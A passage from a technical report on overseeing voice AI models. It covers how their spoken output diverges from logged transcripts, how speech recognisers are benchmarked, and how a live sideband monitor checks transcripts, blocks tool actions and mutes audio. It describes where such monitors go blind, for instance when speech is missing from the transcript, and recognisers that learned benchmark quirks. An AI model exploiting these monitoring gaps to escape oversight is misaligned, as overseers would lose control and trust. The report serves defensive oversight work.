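The measurement method can also easily distort a WER. In the AveraLabs measurements, the reference texts joined consecutive utterances without a space, which merged the last word of one with the first word of the next and inflated every talker's WER. Chen and colleagues therefore rely on the differences between talkers rather than the absolute rates. WER also varies by chance. The talker in their finished system had a WER of 8.8%, and a repeat with the same inputs gave 10.3%, so a change of about a point after a model update may be due to chance.

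WER can also miss sounds that are not words. An earlier AveraLabs talker made a sound before its first word in 3.6% of its outputs. If the recogniser finds no words in such a sound, the WER does not change, so it is worth having the program flag any sound where the transcript has no text.

Unusual words can remain a problem even when the text leads the speech. Züfle and colleagues attribute at least 1% of WER to words that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training data, which F-Actor wrote correctly but mispronounced. In *Stream RAG*, Arora, Khan and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when they gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model spoken factual questions along with search results. Its written answers were right 39.6% of the time. When the model wrote an answer first and then generated speech from that text, 33.8% of the spoken answers were right. The researchers attribute the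 drop mainly to uncommon names. Unusual words include surnames and the names of medicines and products, which in many conversations are the words a reviewer most needs to get right.

### Text that improves while the speech does not

When the Qwen model answered directly in speech, without writing out a full answer first, its accuracy fell further, to 26.3%. Some of that loss may already be in the text, as in the drop that Tan and colleagues found when Step-Audio 2 also spoke. They call the drop the output-mode gap and define it as a difference between two accuracies:

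output-mode gap = accuracy of text-only answers − accuracy of the text stream when the model also speaks

Both accuracies are for the text. The researchers scored the speech separately, using Whisper transcripts. They tested two models that interleave text and audio tokens, Step-Audio-2-mini and Baichuan-Audio-Instruct. The questions were 1,402 spoken mathematics questions from Spoken-MQA and 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, which the researchers converted to speech.

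| Model and question set | Text-only answers | Text stream while speaking | Spoken answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini, Spoken-MQA | 75.32% | 32.45% | 28.67% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, GSM8K | 69.22% | 39.50% | 36.16% |
| Baichuan-Audio-Instruct, Spoken-MQA | 66.26% | 53.85% | 50.14% |
| Baichuan-Audio-Instruct, GSM8K | 58.23% | 47.84% | 43.82% |

The output-mode gap is 10 to 43 percentage points, while the text stream and the speech differ by only 3 to 4 points. Reading either model's text stream would give a fair idea of how often its spoken answers were right.

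Instructions can widen the output-mode gap. Tan and colleagues asked Step-Audio-2-mini 1,000 questions recorded by people, requesting either a short answer or explicit reasoning. Requesting reasoning raised the accuracy of text-only answers from 56.8% to 58.6%, but lowered the accuracy of the text stream from 48.6% to 39.6%.

They then trained the models to close the gap, using a frozen copy of each model in text-only mode as the teacher. The model being trained answers a spoken question in text and speech together. For each text token, the teacher gets the same question and the text so far, but not the audio tokens. Training moves the model's prediction for the next text token towards the teacher's. A preservation term keeps the model's predictions for audio tokens close to the original model's.

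For Step-Audio-2-mini, the results were:

| Version | Spoken-MQA, text stream | Spoken-MQA, speech | GSM8K, text stream | GSM8K, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.45% | 28.67% | 39.50% | 36.16% |
| After training | 58.92% | 36.16% | 56.86% | 35.25% |
| Training without the preservation term | 59.99% | 29.74% | 58.38% | 30.02% |
| Training over the full vocabulary | 60.70% | 11.20% | 55.80% | 13.04% |

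Judging by the text alone, training nearly doubled the model's accuracy on Spoken-MQA, but the spoken answers improved by only 7.5 points. On GSM8K, the text improved by 17 points while the speech got slightly worse, which widened the gap between them from less than 4 points to about 22. A developer who had confirmed before this update that the text was a good guide to the speech would have been wrong to keep assuming so afterwards.

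The last row shows an ablation, in which researchers change one part of a method to see what that part does. The normal training compares the model and the teacher only on the relative probabilities they assign to text tokens, while this version compares them over the full vocabulary, which includes audio tokens. Because the teacher is in text-only mode, the training probably also pushed the model away from producing audio tokens where it should.

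On Spoken-MQA, the ablated version scores highest of the four on its text but by far the lowest on its speech. Of the 1,402 questions, it wrote the right answer to 851 and spoke an answer that scored as right for 157. So for at least 694 questions, a reviewer would find the right answer in the text although the spoken answer scored as wrong.

Some of those spoken answers may have been right, because a recogniser transcribed the speech and a program extracted the answers before they were scored. But recogniser error is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because the original model's speech went through the same recogniser and scored less than 4 points below its text. Either the ablated model spoke different words or its speech had become much harder to transcribe, and the scores don't show which.

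The effect was smaller in Baichuan-Audio-Instruct. On Spoken-MQA, training raised its text accuracy from 53.85% to 60.06% and its spoken accuracy from 50.14% to 53.07%. On GSM8K, spoken accuracy improved slightly more than text accuracy.

Published scores for voice models, too, are sometimes based on the text stream. Chen and colleagues report that their system completed 26% of the spoken tasks in the InteractionBench benchmark. They note that the grading used the text stream, with audio only for the parts of the grader that need it. Before relying on such a score, an overseer should find out which output the evaluators graded.

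### When the written and spoken replies are meant to differ

WER is useful only if the text and the speech are supposed to contain the same words. In *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe Listen-Write-Speak, a model whose text and speech are not supposed to match. In each one-second unit, the model takes in audio and can write text for the user's screen, and when it is replying it also produces words to speak. It might put code or a table on the screen while it explains the main point aloud. The WER between the text and the speech would then be high even if both were correct.

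The researchers instead asked GPT-5 whether the spoken reply was factually consistent with the written one, giving it the user's request and the words of both replies. It judged 589 of 636 pairs (92.6%) consistent. In the other 47, a user could have heard something that conflicted with the written reply.

GPT-5, the judge, read the words that the model passed to a separate speech synthesiser, not the audio. The 92.6% figure therefore does not reflect the synthesiser's mistakes. An overseer could account for them by giving the judge a speech recogniser's transcript of the audio.

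A spoken reply can also agree with the written one and still leave out something important. On the VoiceBench benchmark, the model scored 73.8 overall when most of the grading covered the written and spoken replies together, and 65.7 when it covered the spoken words alone. Zhang and colleagues intend the screen to show the detail, so some difference is natural. But a user who only listens, for example while driving, gets the weaker reply, and a reviewer who reads the written one may overestimate what that user learned.

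The same kind of check would suit GPT-Live, whose logs can contain both a text model's full answer and the shorter version the voice model spoke.

### The gpt-realtime-2 case

In June 2026, a team using OpenAI's voice model gpt-realtime-2 in a survey posted *Bug Report* on OpenAI's developer forum. The team accessed the model through Microsoft Azure, and participants spoke with it in a web browser. The model's task was to help customers of a store called Buyverse choose a protection plan for their devices.

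In the team's example, a participant asks for a plan and says they live in Germany. The model correctly replies that Germany is in the EU region and lists six plans. The participant then hears it continue, "I can help you cancel the subscription; the expiry date is 7/21", and add that they can keep using the plan until then. Nobody has mentioned a subscription, a cancellation or a date. The logged transcript matches the audio through the list of plans and the next word, "I", then stops.

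The transcript has 21 words, and the voice added about 20 more. If the transcript is the reference, the extra words count as insertions and the word error rate (WER) is about 95% (20/21). If the reference is what the participant heard, they count as deletions and the rate is about 49% (20/41). Comparing rates from different sources therefore requires knowing which text was the reference.

The mismatch produced no warning or error. A reviewer reading the log would see a sensible answer that broke off, and would probably assume that the participant had interrupted or the connection had dropped.

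A program could have found two clues without a speech recogniser. The transcript ended mid-sentence, and the audio was about twice as long as the transcript's words would need. A developer can work out how many seconds of audio the model usually produces per word of transcript and flag replies far above that. This would catch long stretches of extra speech but not a changed word.

The team saw the fault two or three times in about two weeks of testing. It asked OpenAI whether the transcript or the audio is the authoritative output, whether any signal reveals a mismatch, and how to recover the missing words. As of 26 August 2026, the thread showed no reply from the company. OpenAI promises that a transcript will always accompany audio output, but a transcript missing half the words would still meet that promise. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* guide for developers now uses the newer gpt-realtime-2.1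 as its example. That version may behave differently, but its release alone is not evidence that the fault has been fixed.

### Other mismatches that developers report

Developers have described many other mismatches on forums. These reports show that such faults can happen, but we can't tell from them how often, because the writers rarely give the total number of conversations.

Some reports concern swapped words. In *Issue with Mismatch Between Realtime Audio and Transcription Text*, a developer who teaches vocabulary with OpenAI's Realtime API hears "please repeat after me, apple" while the transcript reads "banana". Another, who works in Japanese, reports that the text was right but the audio gave a price of 111,000 yen instead of 11,000, and a schedule starting on Thursday instead of Monday. This developer could reproduce the errors, and found that asking the model to write "11 thousand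 yen" helped to some extent. In a long reply, the wrong price would barely change the WER, but the customer would hear a figure ten times too high.

In *Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio skipping letters during "Spelling Out" tasks*, a developer describes a Google voice model that skips letters when it spells names aloud. The assistant is instructed to spell each customer's name and ask for confirmation, which is supposed to catch mishearings. The transcript shows T-H-O-M-P-S-O-N, but the voice may say T-H-M-P-S-N. The customer then appears in the log to be answering the correct spelling, but actually heard a different one. A speech recogniser might well turn the incomplete letters back into "Thompson", so a person may have to listen to the audio to find this fault.

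Several threads describe audio containing speech that is missing from the transcript, often around function calls, which are the model's requests to other software. In *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, a developer finds a function call's arguments in the transcript, while the audio contains unrelated talk, sometimes in another language. In one session, the audio contained more than twice as much speech as the transcript. With the transcript as the reference, the WER would exceed 100% and the consistency score would be negative.

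Another contributor to *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling* heard the model talk about being promoted at work and wishing that "Dad" were there to share the moment. A developer in *Hallucination from Realtime audio API* quotes nearly the same monologue. Since the two developers are unconnected, the monologue probably came from the model rather than their apps. In *RealtimeAPI Producing Infinite Audio Deltas Near Function Call*, a developer reports that the audio fills with buzzing or with repeated phrases such as "calling function now", none of which appears in the transcript. The developer's impression, not based on a count, is that this happens in perhaps one call in 50.

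Transcripts can also include words the voice never said, such as the short closing sentences that developers report in *[Realtime API] Audio is randomly cutting off at the end*. One developer was still asking for a fix 16 months after the first report. The model may not always be at fault. A contributor to *Realtime API with web sockets skips words* suspects that background noise, or the assistant's own voice reaching the microphone, makes the service detect an interruption and cut off the last words. To test this, developers can use headphones or stop sending microphone audio while the assistant speaks. If the missing words return, the interruption setting was probably the cause.

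OpenAI's documentation leaves open whether its output transcript is a text stream from the model or a recogniser's version of the audio. Several of these reports suggest it is a text stream. A recogniser would be unlikely to transcribe a clear "apple" as "banana", and even less likely to output function arguments that nobody spoke or a closing sentence that is missing from the audio. A text stream could contain all of these. The reports do not settle the question for current models, because they cover several versions of the API and none of the developers was testing where the transcript comes from. But they are a good reason not to treat OpenAI's output transcript as an independent record of what the user heard.

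## Judging the recogniser that makes the transcript

In OpenAI's Realtime API, a separate speech recogniser produces the input transcript. An overseer who wants to compare a model's text with its speech needs a recogniser for the output audio too. The best recognisers now have published error rates of about 2%, but those rates come mostly from recordings of people speaking fairly clear English and weight every word equally. An overseer needs to know how well a recogniser does on other kinds of audio and how often it gets the important words wrong.

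### How recognition benchmarks work

A benchmark has three parts: recordings, a reference text for each recording, and rules for comparing the recogniser's output with the reference. The AI company Hugging Face hosts one of the largest. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, compare more than 60 systems on ten datasets under a single set of rules. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a smaller benchmark of about eight hours of English speech from three sources:

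- **AA-AgentTalk** (half of the score): 469 recordings of people reading out the kind of thing customers tell voice assistants.
- **VoxPopuli** (a quarter): speeches in the European Parliament.
- **Earnings22** (a quarter): company earnings calls, with technical language and overlapping speakers.

A recogniser's error rate can vary widely across the three sets of recordings. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led the benchmark in February 2026 with a combined score of 2.3%, but its error rate was 4.1% on the earnings calls and 1.6% and 1.8% on the other two sets.

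Artificial Analysis keeps AA-AgentTalk private so that developers can't train on it. According to the company's *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), participants from 17 accent groups read prompts aloud on their own phones and computers, about 70% of them in quiet rooms. Staff then reviewed about 1,300 recordings and kept 469. One prompt has the speaker give an account number wrongly and correct it, but scripted speech still lacks most of the false starts and interruptions of real conversation.

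Reference texts also contain mistakes. When Artificial Analysis corrected the references for VoxPopuli and Earnings22 by hand, the average word error rate fell by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on Earnings22. Mistakes in the references had therefore added more to the measured error rate than the best recognisers' total error rate today.

Before scoring, software normalises both texts. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes a program that removes filler words such as "um", expands contractions, and accepts alternative spellings of some names, such as "Mateo" and "Matteo". This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means a recogniser with a very low WER may still leave out hesitations or misspell a customer's name.

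Benchmarks also distinguish between completed files and streaming. With a completed file, the recogniser can use later words to interpret earlier ones. A streaming recogniser works while the person is still talking, issuing partial transcripts that it may revise before the final one. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026) reports that final transcripts were only about 0.7 points more accurate on average than the first partial transcript after the speaker stopped, but for OpenAI's GPT Realtime Whisper, the WER fell from 7.5% in that partial transcript to 5.1% in the final one. With such a recogniser, the text a supervisor reads live can be noticeably worse than the text in the log.

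### Standings in late 2026

These are selected scores for completed files in late November 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*:

| Recogniser | Company | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | Alibaba | 1.7% |
| Scribe v3 | ElevenLabs | 1.9% |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Microsoft | 2.0% |
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | Mistral | 2.1% |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 2.3% |
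| StepAudio 3 ASR | StepFun | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | 2.6% |
| GPT Transcribe | OpenAI | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | OpenAI | 4.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 | OpenAI (open model) | 4.1% to 10.1% |

The range for Whisper Large v3 comes from different companies hosting the same model, so an overseer should find out both which recogniser is used and who runs it. Scores can also change after launch. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis as giving StepAudio 3 ASR a WER of 1.7% on 22 September. Two months later the leaderboard showed 2.5%, although the benchmark's version number had not changed.

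The full leaderboard also includes Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, from the audio-native Qwen family, with a WER of 13.5%, compared with 1.7% for Alibaba's specialised recogniser. This gap is a reason for caution about second-pass transcription, where an audio-native model transcribes the speech it received, because a model can be good at conversation and still transcribe poorly.

The most accurate streaming model has changed quickly. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that the model ranked first for accuracy among 32 streaming models on Artificial Analysis. Its comparison includes Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe, which is absent from the November leaderboard for completed files. On 1 October, Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming took the lead with a WER of 2.5% and delivered its text 0.13 seconds after the end of speech, according to an Artificial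 Analysis post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026). Google's streaming model, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live, had scored 4.0% at its release on 26 August, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5* (2026).

The newest figures come from the developers. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5*, published on 3 December 2026, reports an average word error rate of 4.5% over 64 languages on the multilingual benchmark FLEURS. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, published two days earlier, reports that its larger model beat OpenAI's and Google's models on FLEURS, averaged over 45 languages, and matched MAI-Transcribe-2.

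The difference between 2.0% and 2.1% is one word in a thousand, so an overseer choosing between the leaders can largely ignore their ranking. How they perform on the overseer's own audio matters more.

### Recognisers that have learned the test

Some recognisers score well on public benchmarks partly because they have learned patterns specific to those benchmarks. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to detect this. The voice AI company Hume applied them to 11 open models.

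The first test uses mistakes in the VoxPopuli reference texts. The researchers ran four recognisers over the recordings and found 1,113 places where all four agreed with each other against the reference, affecting 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. In a subset that people had also checked, 93% of these places matched the human corrections. A recogniser that follows the audio should disagree with the reference in these places.

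In one clip, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript leaves out "Thank you". Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, report that six of the 11 recognisers left it out too. Across the dataset, recognisers that tended to reproduce such reference errors did so 18 to 30% of the time. The ones with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli were the most likely to reproduce them.

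The second test silences a number in a recording and checks whether the recogniser still writes it. The third uses words that can be spelled two ways, such as "Mr" and "Mister". VoxPopuli uses one spelling and the audiobook benchmark LibriSpeech uses the other. A recogniser choosing at random would match the expected spelling about half the time, but some matched it roughly 90% of the time, apparently because they identified each clip's dataset from its sound.

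The recognisers could usually still transcribe the words they had left out. Some omitted phrases reappeared when the researchers asked for a translation instead of a transcript, or cut away the surrounding audio. Adding VoxPopuli audio to the end of other clips could also make an accurate transcript wrong. Sound from elsewhere in a recording can therefore change how a recogniser transcribes a word.

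This behaviour often weakened on new recordings, so it may do little direct harm to an overseer's transcripts. The main problem is that it inflates public scores. Artificial Analysis reduces this problem by using corrected references and its private recordings. Hugging Face has added a "Benchmark fitting" tab to its leaderboard that shows results from two of the three tests.

### What an average error rate hides

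Suppose a voice model gives a 200-word reply and the transcript leaves out one "not". The word error rate (WER) is 1/200, or 0.5%, which is better than any score on the leaderboard. But the transcript means the opposite of what the user heard. A recogniser with a WER of 2% would get about four words wrong in the same reply, and the score doesn't show whether one of them is a "not".

Recognisers with almost the same WER can differ a lot in how well they preserve numbers and other exact values. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test with 300 recordings of people at work, containing 1,482 values such as phone numbers, dates and file paths. Whisper Large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values (losing about 188) and Parakeet only 78.81% (losing about 314).

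Each recording contains about five values. If the errors were independent, Whisper would get every value right in about half of the recordings, and Parakeet in fewer than a third. The scoring is also lenient, because a language model marks a value correct whenever it can recover it from the transcript. A booking system that needs an email address in exactly the right form could fail more often.

Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2 Model Card* calls transcribing acronyms and names correctly "very challenging". Mistral found that building its own recogniser on a larger text model improved transcription of the names of medicines, places and well-known people. Customers' surnames probably benefit less, since they may not appear in the text model's training data. Neither company gives an error rate for names alone.

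**Overlapping speakers and noise.** The lowest streaming error rate in June 2026 was 2.8% on AA-AgentTalk and 5.3% on Earnings22, where people talk over each other. Technical vocabulary probably explains part of the difference. Microsoft reports that MAI-Transcribe-2.5 has the lowest error rate of any model tested on WildASR, a synthetic benchmark of noise, accents and other difficulties, but that ranking doesn't show how many words the model gets wrong.

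With several speakers, a recogniser can also assign the right words to the wrong speaker. Artificial Analysis measures this with the word diarization error rate, the share of words that the recogniser assigns to the wrong speaker or to nobody. If a transcript of 200 words has 12 under the wrong speaker and 4 under none, the rate is 8%. An overseer can avoid most of this problem by recording the user and the voice model on separate channels.

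Hugging Face has been adding recordings of particular accents to its leaderboard. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced the latest two on 6 November. If many users speak with one of these accents, an overseer can learn more from results like these than from an average over 17 accent groups.

Age also makes a large difference. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* reports that an open recogniser trained on children's speech had a WER of 5% for children aged 12 and over, about 10% for those aged 5 to 11, and 31% for those aged 3 and 4. This recogniser makes roughly half as many errors as the leading open alternatives. A parent or regulator reading transcripts from a talking toy should therefore expect the child's side to be wrong quite often.

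**Less-resourced languages.** An average over many languages can hide a very bad result in one of them. If one language had a WER of 30% and the other 63 averaged 4.1%, the average would still be Microsoft's 4.5%. Averages over different sets of languages are also hard to compare. *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (Microsoft AI, 2026) gives Microsoft's previous figure, 5.2% over 60 languages. The newer average leaves out Serbian because some recognisers write it in Cyrillic and others in the Latin alphabet, and WER would count the mismatches as errors. An overseer should ask for the result in each language users speak.

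### Scores from live captioning

Television captioners had to deal with the limits of WER long before voice models existed. One of their measures is the NER score, which Romero-Fresco and Martínez (2015) set out in *Accuracy Rate in Live Subtitling*. It is unrelated to named entity recognition, which has the same abbreviation. The formula is:

NER score = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions (the full method also counts punctuation marks). E is the total deduction for edition errors, which come from a captioner's choices, such as leaving out something important. R is the total deduction for recognition errors, where the software gets a word wrong. A person grades each error:

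| Grade | Deduction | What the viewer experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.25 | Can follow the meaning despite the error |
| Standard | 0.5 | Loses some information or notices that something is wrong |
| Serious | 1 | Gets a false meaning that seems plausible |

Captions usually need a score of at least 98% to count as acceptable.

The NER score and WER can rank two transcripts differently. Suppose a voice model speaks 100 words, including "You should not take these tablets with alcohol." Transcript A's only error is omitting "not", while Transcript B's only errors are three harmless substitutions, such as "a" for "the".

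| Transcript | Errors | WER | NER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 serious | 1/100 = 1% | (99 − 1)/99 = 98.99% |
| B | 3 minor | 3/100 = 3% | (100 − 0.75)/100 = 99.25% |

WER ranks A first and NER ranks B first. B is clearly the better record of the advice, but A also passes NER's 98% threshold, even though it reverses the advice. A transcript with a single serious error fails only if it has fewer than 50 words. In a 200-word reply, the missing "not" would leave the NER score at about 99.5%.

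An overseer could therefore keep the grades but replace the threshold with a count of serious errors. The rules for edition errors would also need some changes, because NER allows captioners to leave out words that add little and so might not penalise the loss of "I think" or "probably". Those words matter to someone judging whether a model expressed suitable uncertainty.

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets no percentage for television captions. Its 2014 rules have four criteria:

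- **Accuracy:** the captions match the spoken words, in order, with names and numbers correct. They also identify speakers and convey sounds such as music.
- **Synchronicity:** the captions appear at about the same time as the speech.
- **Completeness:** the captions run from the beginning of the programme to the end.
- **Placement:** the captions don't cover other important things on the screen.

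The FCC makes some allowance for live programmes. Its rules don't apply to voice assistants, but the first three criteria are a useful checklist for transcripts. In the gpt-realtime-2 case, for example, every word in the log was accurate, but the log would fail on completeness because it stopped halfway through the reply.

### Invented text

Recognisers sometimes write words that nobody said. In the best-known study of this, *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested the version of Whisper that OpenAI offered in 2023. They used 13,140 short clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded interviews. Some speakers have aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to produce or understand language, and others are a comparison group without it.

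The researchers ran Whisper on the clips at two different times. Invented text often changes from one run to the next, so they looked for passages that differed and checked them by hand. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio. In one, the speaker mentioned a boy and an umbrella, and Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people.

The researchers judged 38% of the inventions to be harmful, for example because they described violence or attributed a false relationship or health condition to someone. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of clips) than for the comparison group (1.2%). They were also more common in clips with more time without speech. The percentages describe a 2023 model and should not be applied to the recognisers that now top the leaderboards.

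An invention in one clip out of a hundred hardly changes an average WER, so a low score doesn't rule such inventions out.

In a more recent test, Hume silenced numbers in speech recordings. On LibriSpeech, some of the recognisers with the best benchmark scores still wrote the exact missing number in roughly 30 to 40% of cases. In a VoxPopuli clip about the "2011 draft budget", one recogniser wrote "2011" even though the researchers had silenced it.

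A recogniser could supply a missing number because it fits the sentence, or because the surrounding sound gives a clue. Lebryk and colleagues separate the two with a quantity called audio lift:

audio lift = [log P(*number* | *audio*) − log P(*number* | *silence*)] / *number of characters*

Both probabilities also depend on the text before and after the number. The first is measured with only the number silenced, and the second with the whole recording silenced. If the recogniser gives "2011" a probability of 20% with the surrounding audio and 2% with complete silence, the lift is (log 0.20 − log 0.02)/4, or about 0.58 with natural logarithms. A positive value means that the other sound in the clip made the missing number more likely, although that sound should contain almost no information about which number the speaker used.

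For several recognisers, recovery was lower on newly collected recordings, so the rate on a voice model's speech may be well below 30 to 40%. An overseer can measure this rate directly by silencing numbers in some recordings of the model and counting how often the recogniser writes a number anyway. Running the recogniser twice, as in *Careless Whisper*, is another easy check, but it misses any invented text that is the same both times.

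A reviewer can mistakenly blame the model for text that the recogniser invented. If the recogniser adds a sentence during a pause in the model's speech, the comparison with the output transcript will show extra words, just as it would if the model had said them. A program can flag text that the recogniser produced where the recording contains no speech, and a person can listen to those parts first.

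### How garbled speech becomes a plausible sentence

Invented sentences are at least conspicuous. It is harder to notice a recogniser correcting the very fault that a reviewer is looking for.

To transcribe a recording, a recogniser has to weigh how well some words match the sound against how likely those words are in the first place:

score(*words*) = P(*sound* | *words*) × P(*words*)

Older speech recognisers used one model to score how well the words matched the audio and another to score how likely the words were as a sentence. Current ones use a single neural network that learns both together, but they still trade one off against the other. Favouring the likelier sentence usually helps, because people mumble and microphones pick up noise, and the likelier sentence is usually the one the speaker meant.

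But when the task is to find mistakes in a voice model's speech, the same preference can hide them. Suppose a health assistant's text stream contains the sentence "For the itching, your doctor prescribed hydroxyzine." Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. The voice mispronounces it so that it sounds more like hydralazine, which is a blood pressure drug. With made-up but reasonable probabilities, the recogniser's choice looks like this:

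| Word | Match with the sound | Likelihood in this sentence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| hydralazine | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| hydroxyzine | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The sound favours hydralazine by three to one, but the context favours hydroxyzine by a hundred to one, so the recogniser writes "hydroxyzine". Because this matches the text stream, the comparison shows no divergence, even though the patient heard the name of the wrong drug, hydralazine.

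Some features that make a recogniser better for users may make this problem worse. MAI-Transcribe-2.5 accepts up to 10,000 keywords, such as product and medicine names, and becomes more likely to write them. This helps when a customer mentions a product, but when the recogniser is checking the voice model's speech, the same list could turn a mispronounced product name into the correct one. I would leave keyword lists off for that check. A larger text model inside the recogniser may have a similar effect, because it can draw on more medicine names to predict the one that fits.

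A second recogniser can help if it makes different mistakes. The panel of four recognisers that Lebryk and colleagues used to find faulty references would also work on a voice model's output. If all four disagree with the output transcript in the same way, the transcript is probably wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that it is right, because all four favour likely sentences and may have made the same correction.

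Another option is to give the recogniser only a short piece of audio around an important word, which removes most of the context. This worked for some omitted phrases in Hume's tests, although the context there was how a benchmark's recordings sounded, not the meaning of a sentence. Words cut off at either end may also cause new errors.

A phonetic recogniser writes down speech sounds instead of words, so it is less likely to turn a garbled word into a real one. The children's speech project also released one, partly to screen children for speech disorders. It got 16% of sounds wrong for speakers aged 12 and over. With that many errors, it could help choose which words a person should listen to, but it couldn't reliably show what the voice said.

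### Tests on synthetic speech

Almost all of these error rates come from recordings of people, but the recogniser that checks a voice model's output transcribes synthetic speech. That may be easier, because synthetic speech usually has no background noise, or harder, because it can go wrong in ways that human speech doesn't.

Two related projects give a partial answer. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) takes VoxPopuli clips where recognisers reproduced a faulty reference and has a speech synthesiser speak the correct sentence, once in a generic voice and once in a voice like the original speaker's. The recognisers transcribed the same content correctly outside the benchmark setting. Hume published detailed results for the "Thank you, Mr President" clip:

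| Version of the sentence | Recognisers that left out "Thank you" |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 6 of 11 |
| Synthetic copy of the same speaker's voice | 5 of 11 |
| Synthetic copy of a more recent parliamentary speaker's voice | 1 of 11 |
| Generic synthetic voice | 0 of 11 |

So synthetic speech was not in itself a problem for the recognisers, which did best on the voice unrelated to the benchmark. But the test used one sentence, which the synthesiser spoke correctly, so it is weak evidence of what a recogniser writes when a voice skips letters, slurs a medicine's name or changes a price.

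Other benchmarks use synthetic audio for different purposes. Artificial Analysis mixes real and synthetic conversations in its test of who said what, and WildASR uses synthetic examples to test recognition of noisy and accented speech. The 4.5% WER that Züfle and colleagues measured on their scripted synthetic conversations is closer to what an overseer needs, but it covers only one dataset.

No public benchmark appears to measure how well recognisers transcribe the speech of audio-native models for oversight. Such a benchmark would need recordings of those models with known faults in them, such as dropped negations, wrong digits and garbled names, along with a careful human transcript of each. Its main score could be the share of faults that are still visible in the recogniser's text:

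fault recall = faults visible in the transcript / faults present in the audio

The evaluation would also have to count false alarms, where the model spoke correctly and the recogniser introduced the error. A recogniser with a word error rate of 3% that preserves nearly every fault in the model's speech would be more useful to an overseer than one with a rate of 2% that corrects half of those faults.

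An organisation could build a small version for its own voice model. It could record the model reading sentences with deliberate mistakes, such as "take one table with food", and have someone listen to confirm that the model spoke the mistakes. Running several recognisers over those recordings would show which write "table" and which correct it to "tablet".

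## Acting on transcripts while the conversation is running

A program that reads the transcript during the conversation can sometimes prevent harm, for example by blocking a payment or cutting off the model's speech, while a reviewer who finds a mistake in the log afterward can only deal with its consequences. This requires transcription that is fast as well as accurate, because speech can't be taken back once the user has heard it.

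### How a live monitor works

OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* describes a monitor that developers can build around the voice model. In a browser app, the audio travels directly between the user and OpenAI. The developer's server joins the same session over a second connection, called a sideband, which carries the transcript and accepts commands. Suppose a caller asks an appointment assistant to change another person's booking. The monitor works as follows:

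1. The server receives fragments of each speaker's words with approximate times. For example, "What is" might cover the interval from 1,000 to 1,200 milliseconds after the session began. The server joins each speaker's fragments in order.
2. When enough new text has arrived, the server sends it to a small, fast model. OpenAI suggests gpt-5.6-luna with low reasoning effort. This model checks the user's words for things like jailbreak attempts, and the assistant's words for unsupported claims.
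3. The small model returns a short verdict, such as "triggered: true".
4. The application marks the request as blocked. It looks for that mark before it runs any tool, including work already in the queue.
5. The application sends the voice model a corrective instruction, such as to stop speaking, refuse briefly and wait.
6. If the user must not hear the rest, the application mutes the output and discards any audio waiting in the player.

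Blocking the action is the most dependable of these interventions because ordinary code does it, whatever the voice model says. OpenAI advises keeping an action blocked if the check on it fails or times out. The assistant could refuse aloud while the booking still changes, so developers who test such a monitor should look at the booking record as well as the reply.

A corrective instruction works only if the voice model follows it. The service acknowledges the instruction, but OpenAI warns that the model may respond before using all of it. When a conversation fills more than 90% of the model's 128,000-token context, the service starts a replacement voice engine with the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, some of it summarised. This could remove a correction from early in a long call, so the application should probably repeat any that still matter. Developers should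 write the corrections themselves, because copying the user's words into one would let the user give the model instructions.

Stopping playback requires control of the player or of a relay that carries the audio. The sideband alone can't do it, and muting the microphone doesn't stop the assistant from talking.

The monitor also can't react to words that are missing from its text. In the gpt-realtime-2 case, a check on the transcript would have missed the extra speech about cancelling a subscription. The sideband also carries a copy of the output audio, so a server could run its own speech recogniser on that audio and check the resulting text as well, though this would add some delay.

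### Checking in parallel or holding the audio

In the procedure above, the checks run in parallel with the conversation, so the listener may hear a sentence before the monitor has checked it. The alternative is to hold the audio until its transcript passes the checks. OpenAI recommends parallel checks for most applications.

The difference is easier to see with numbers. OpenAI publishes no figures for how long transcripts take to arrive, so these are assumptions that a developer should replace with measurements:

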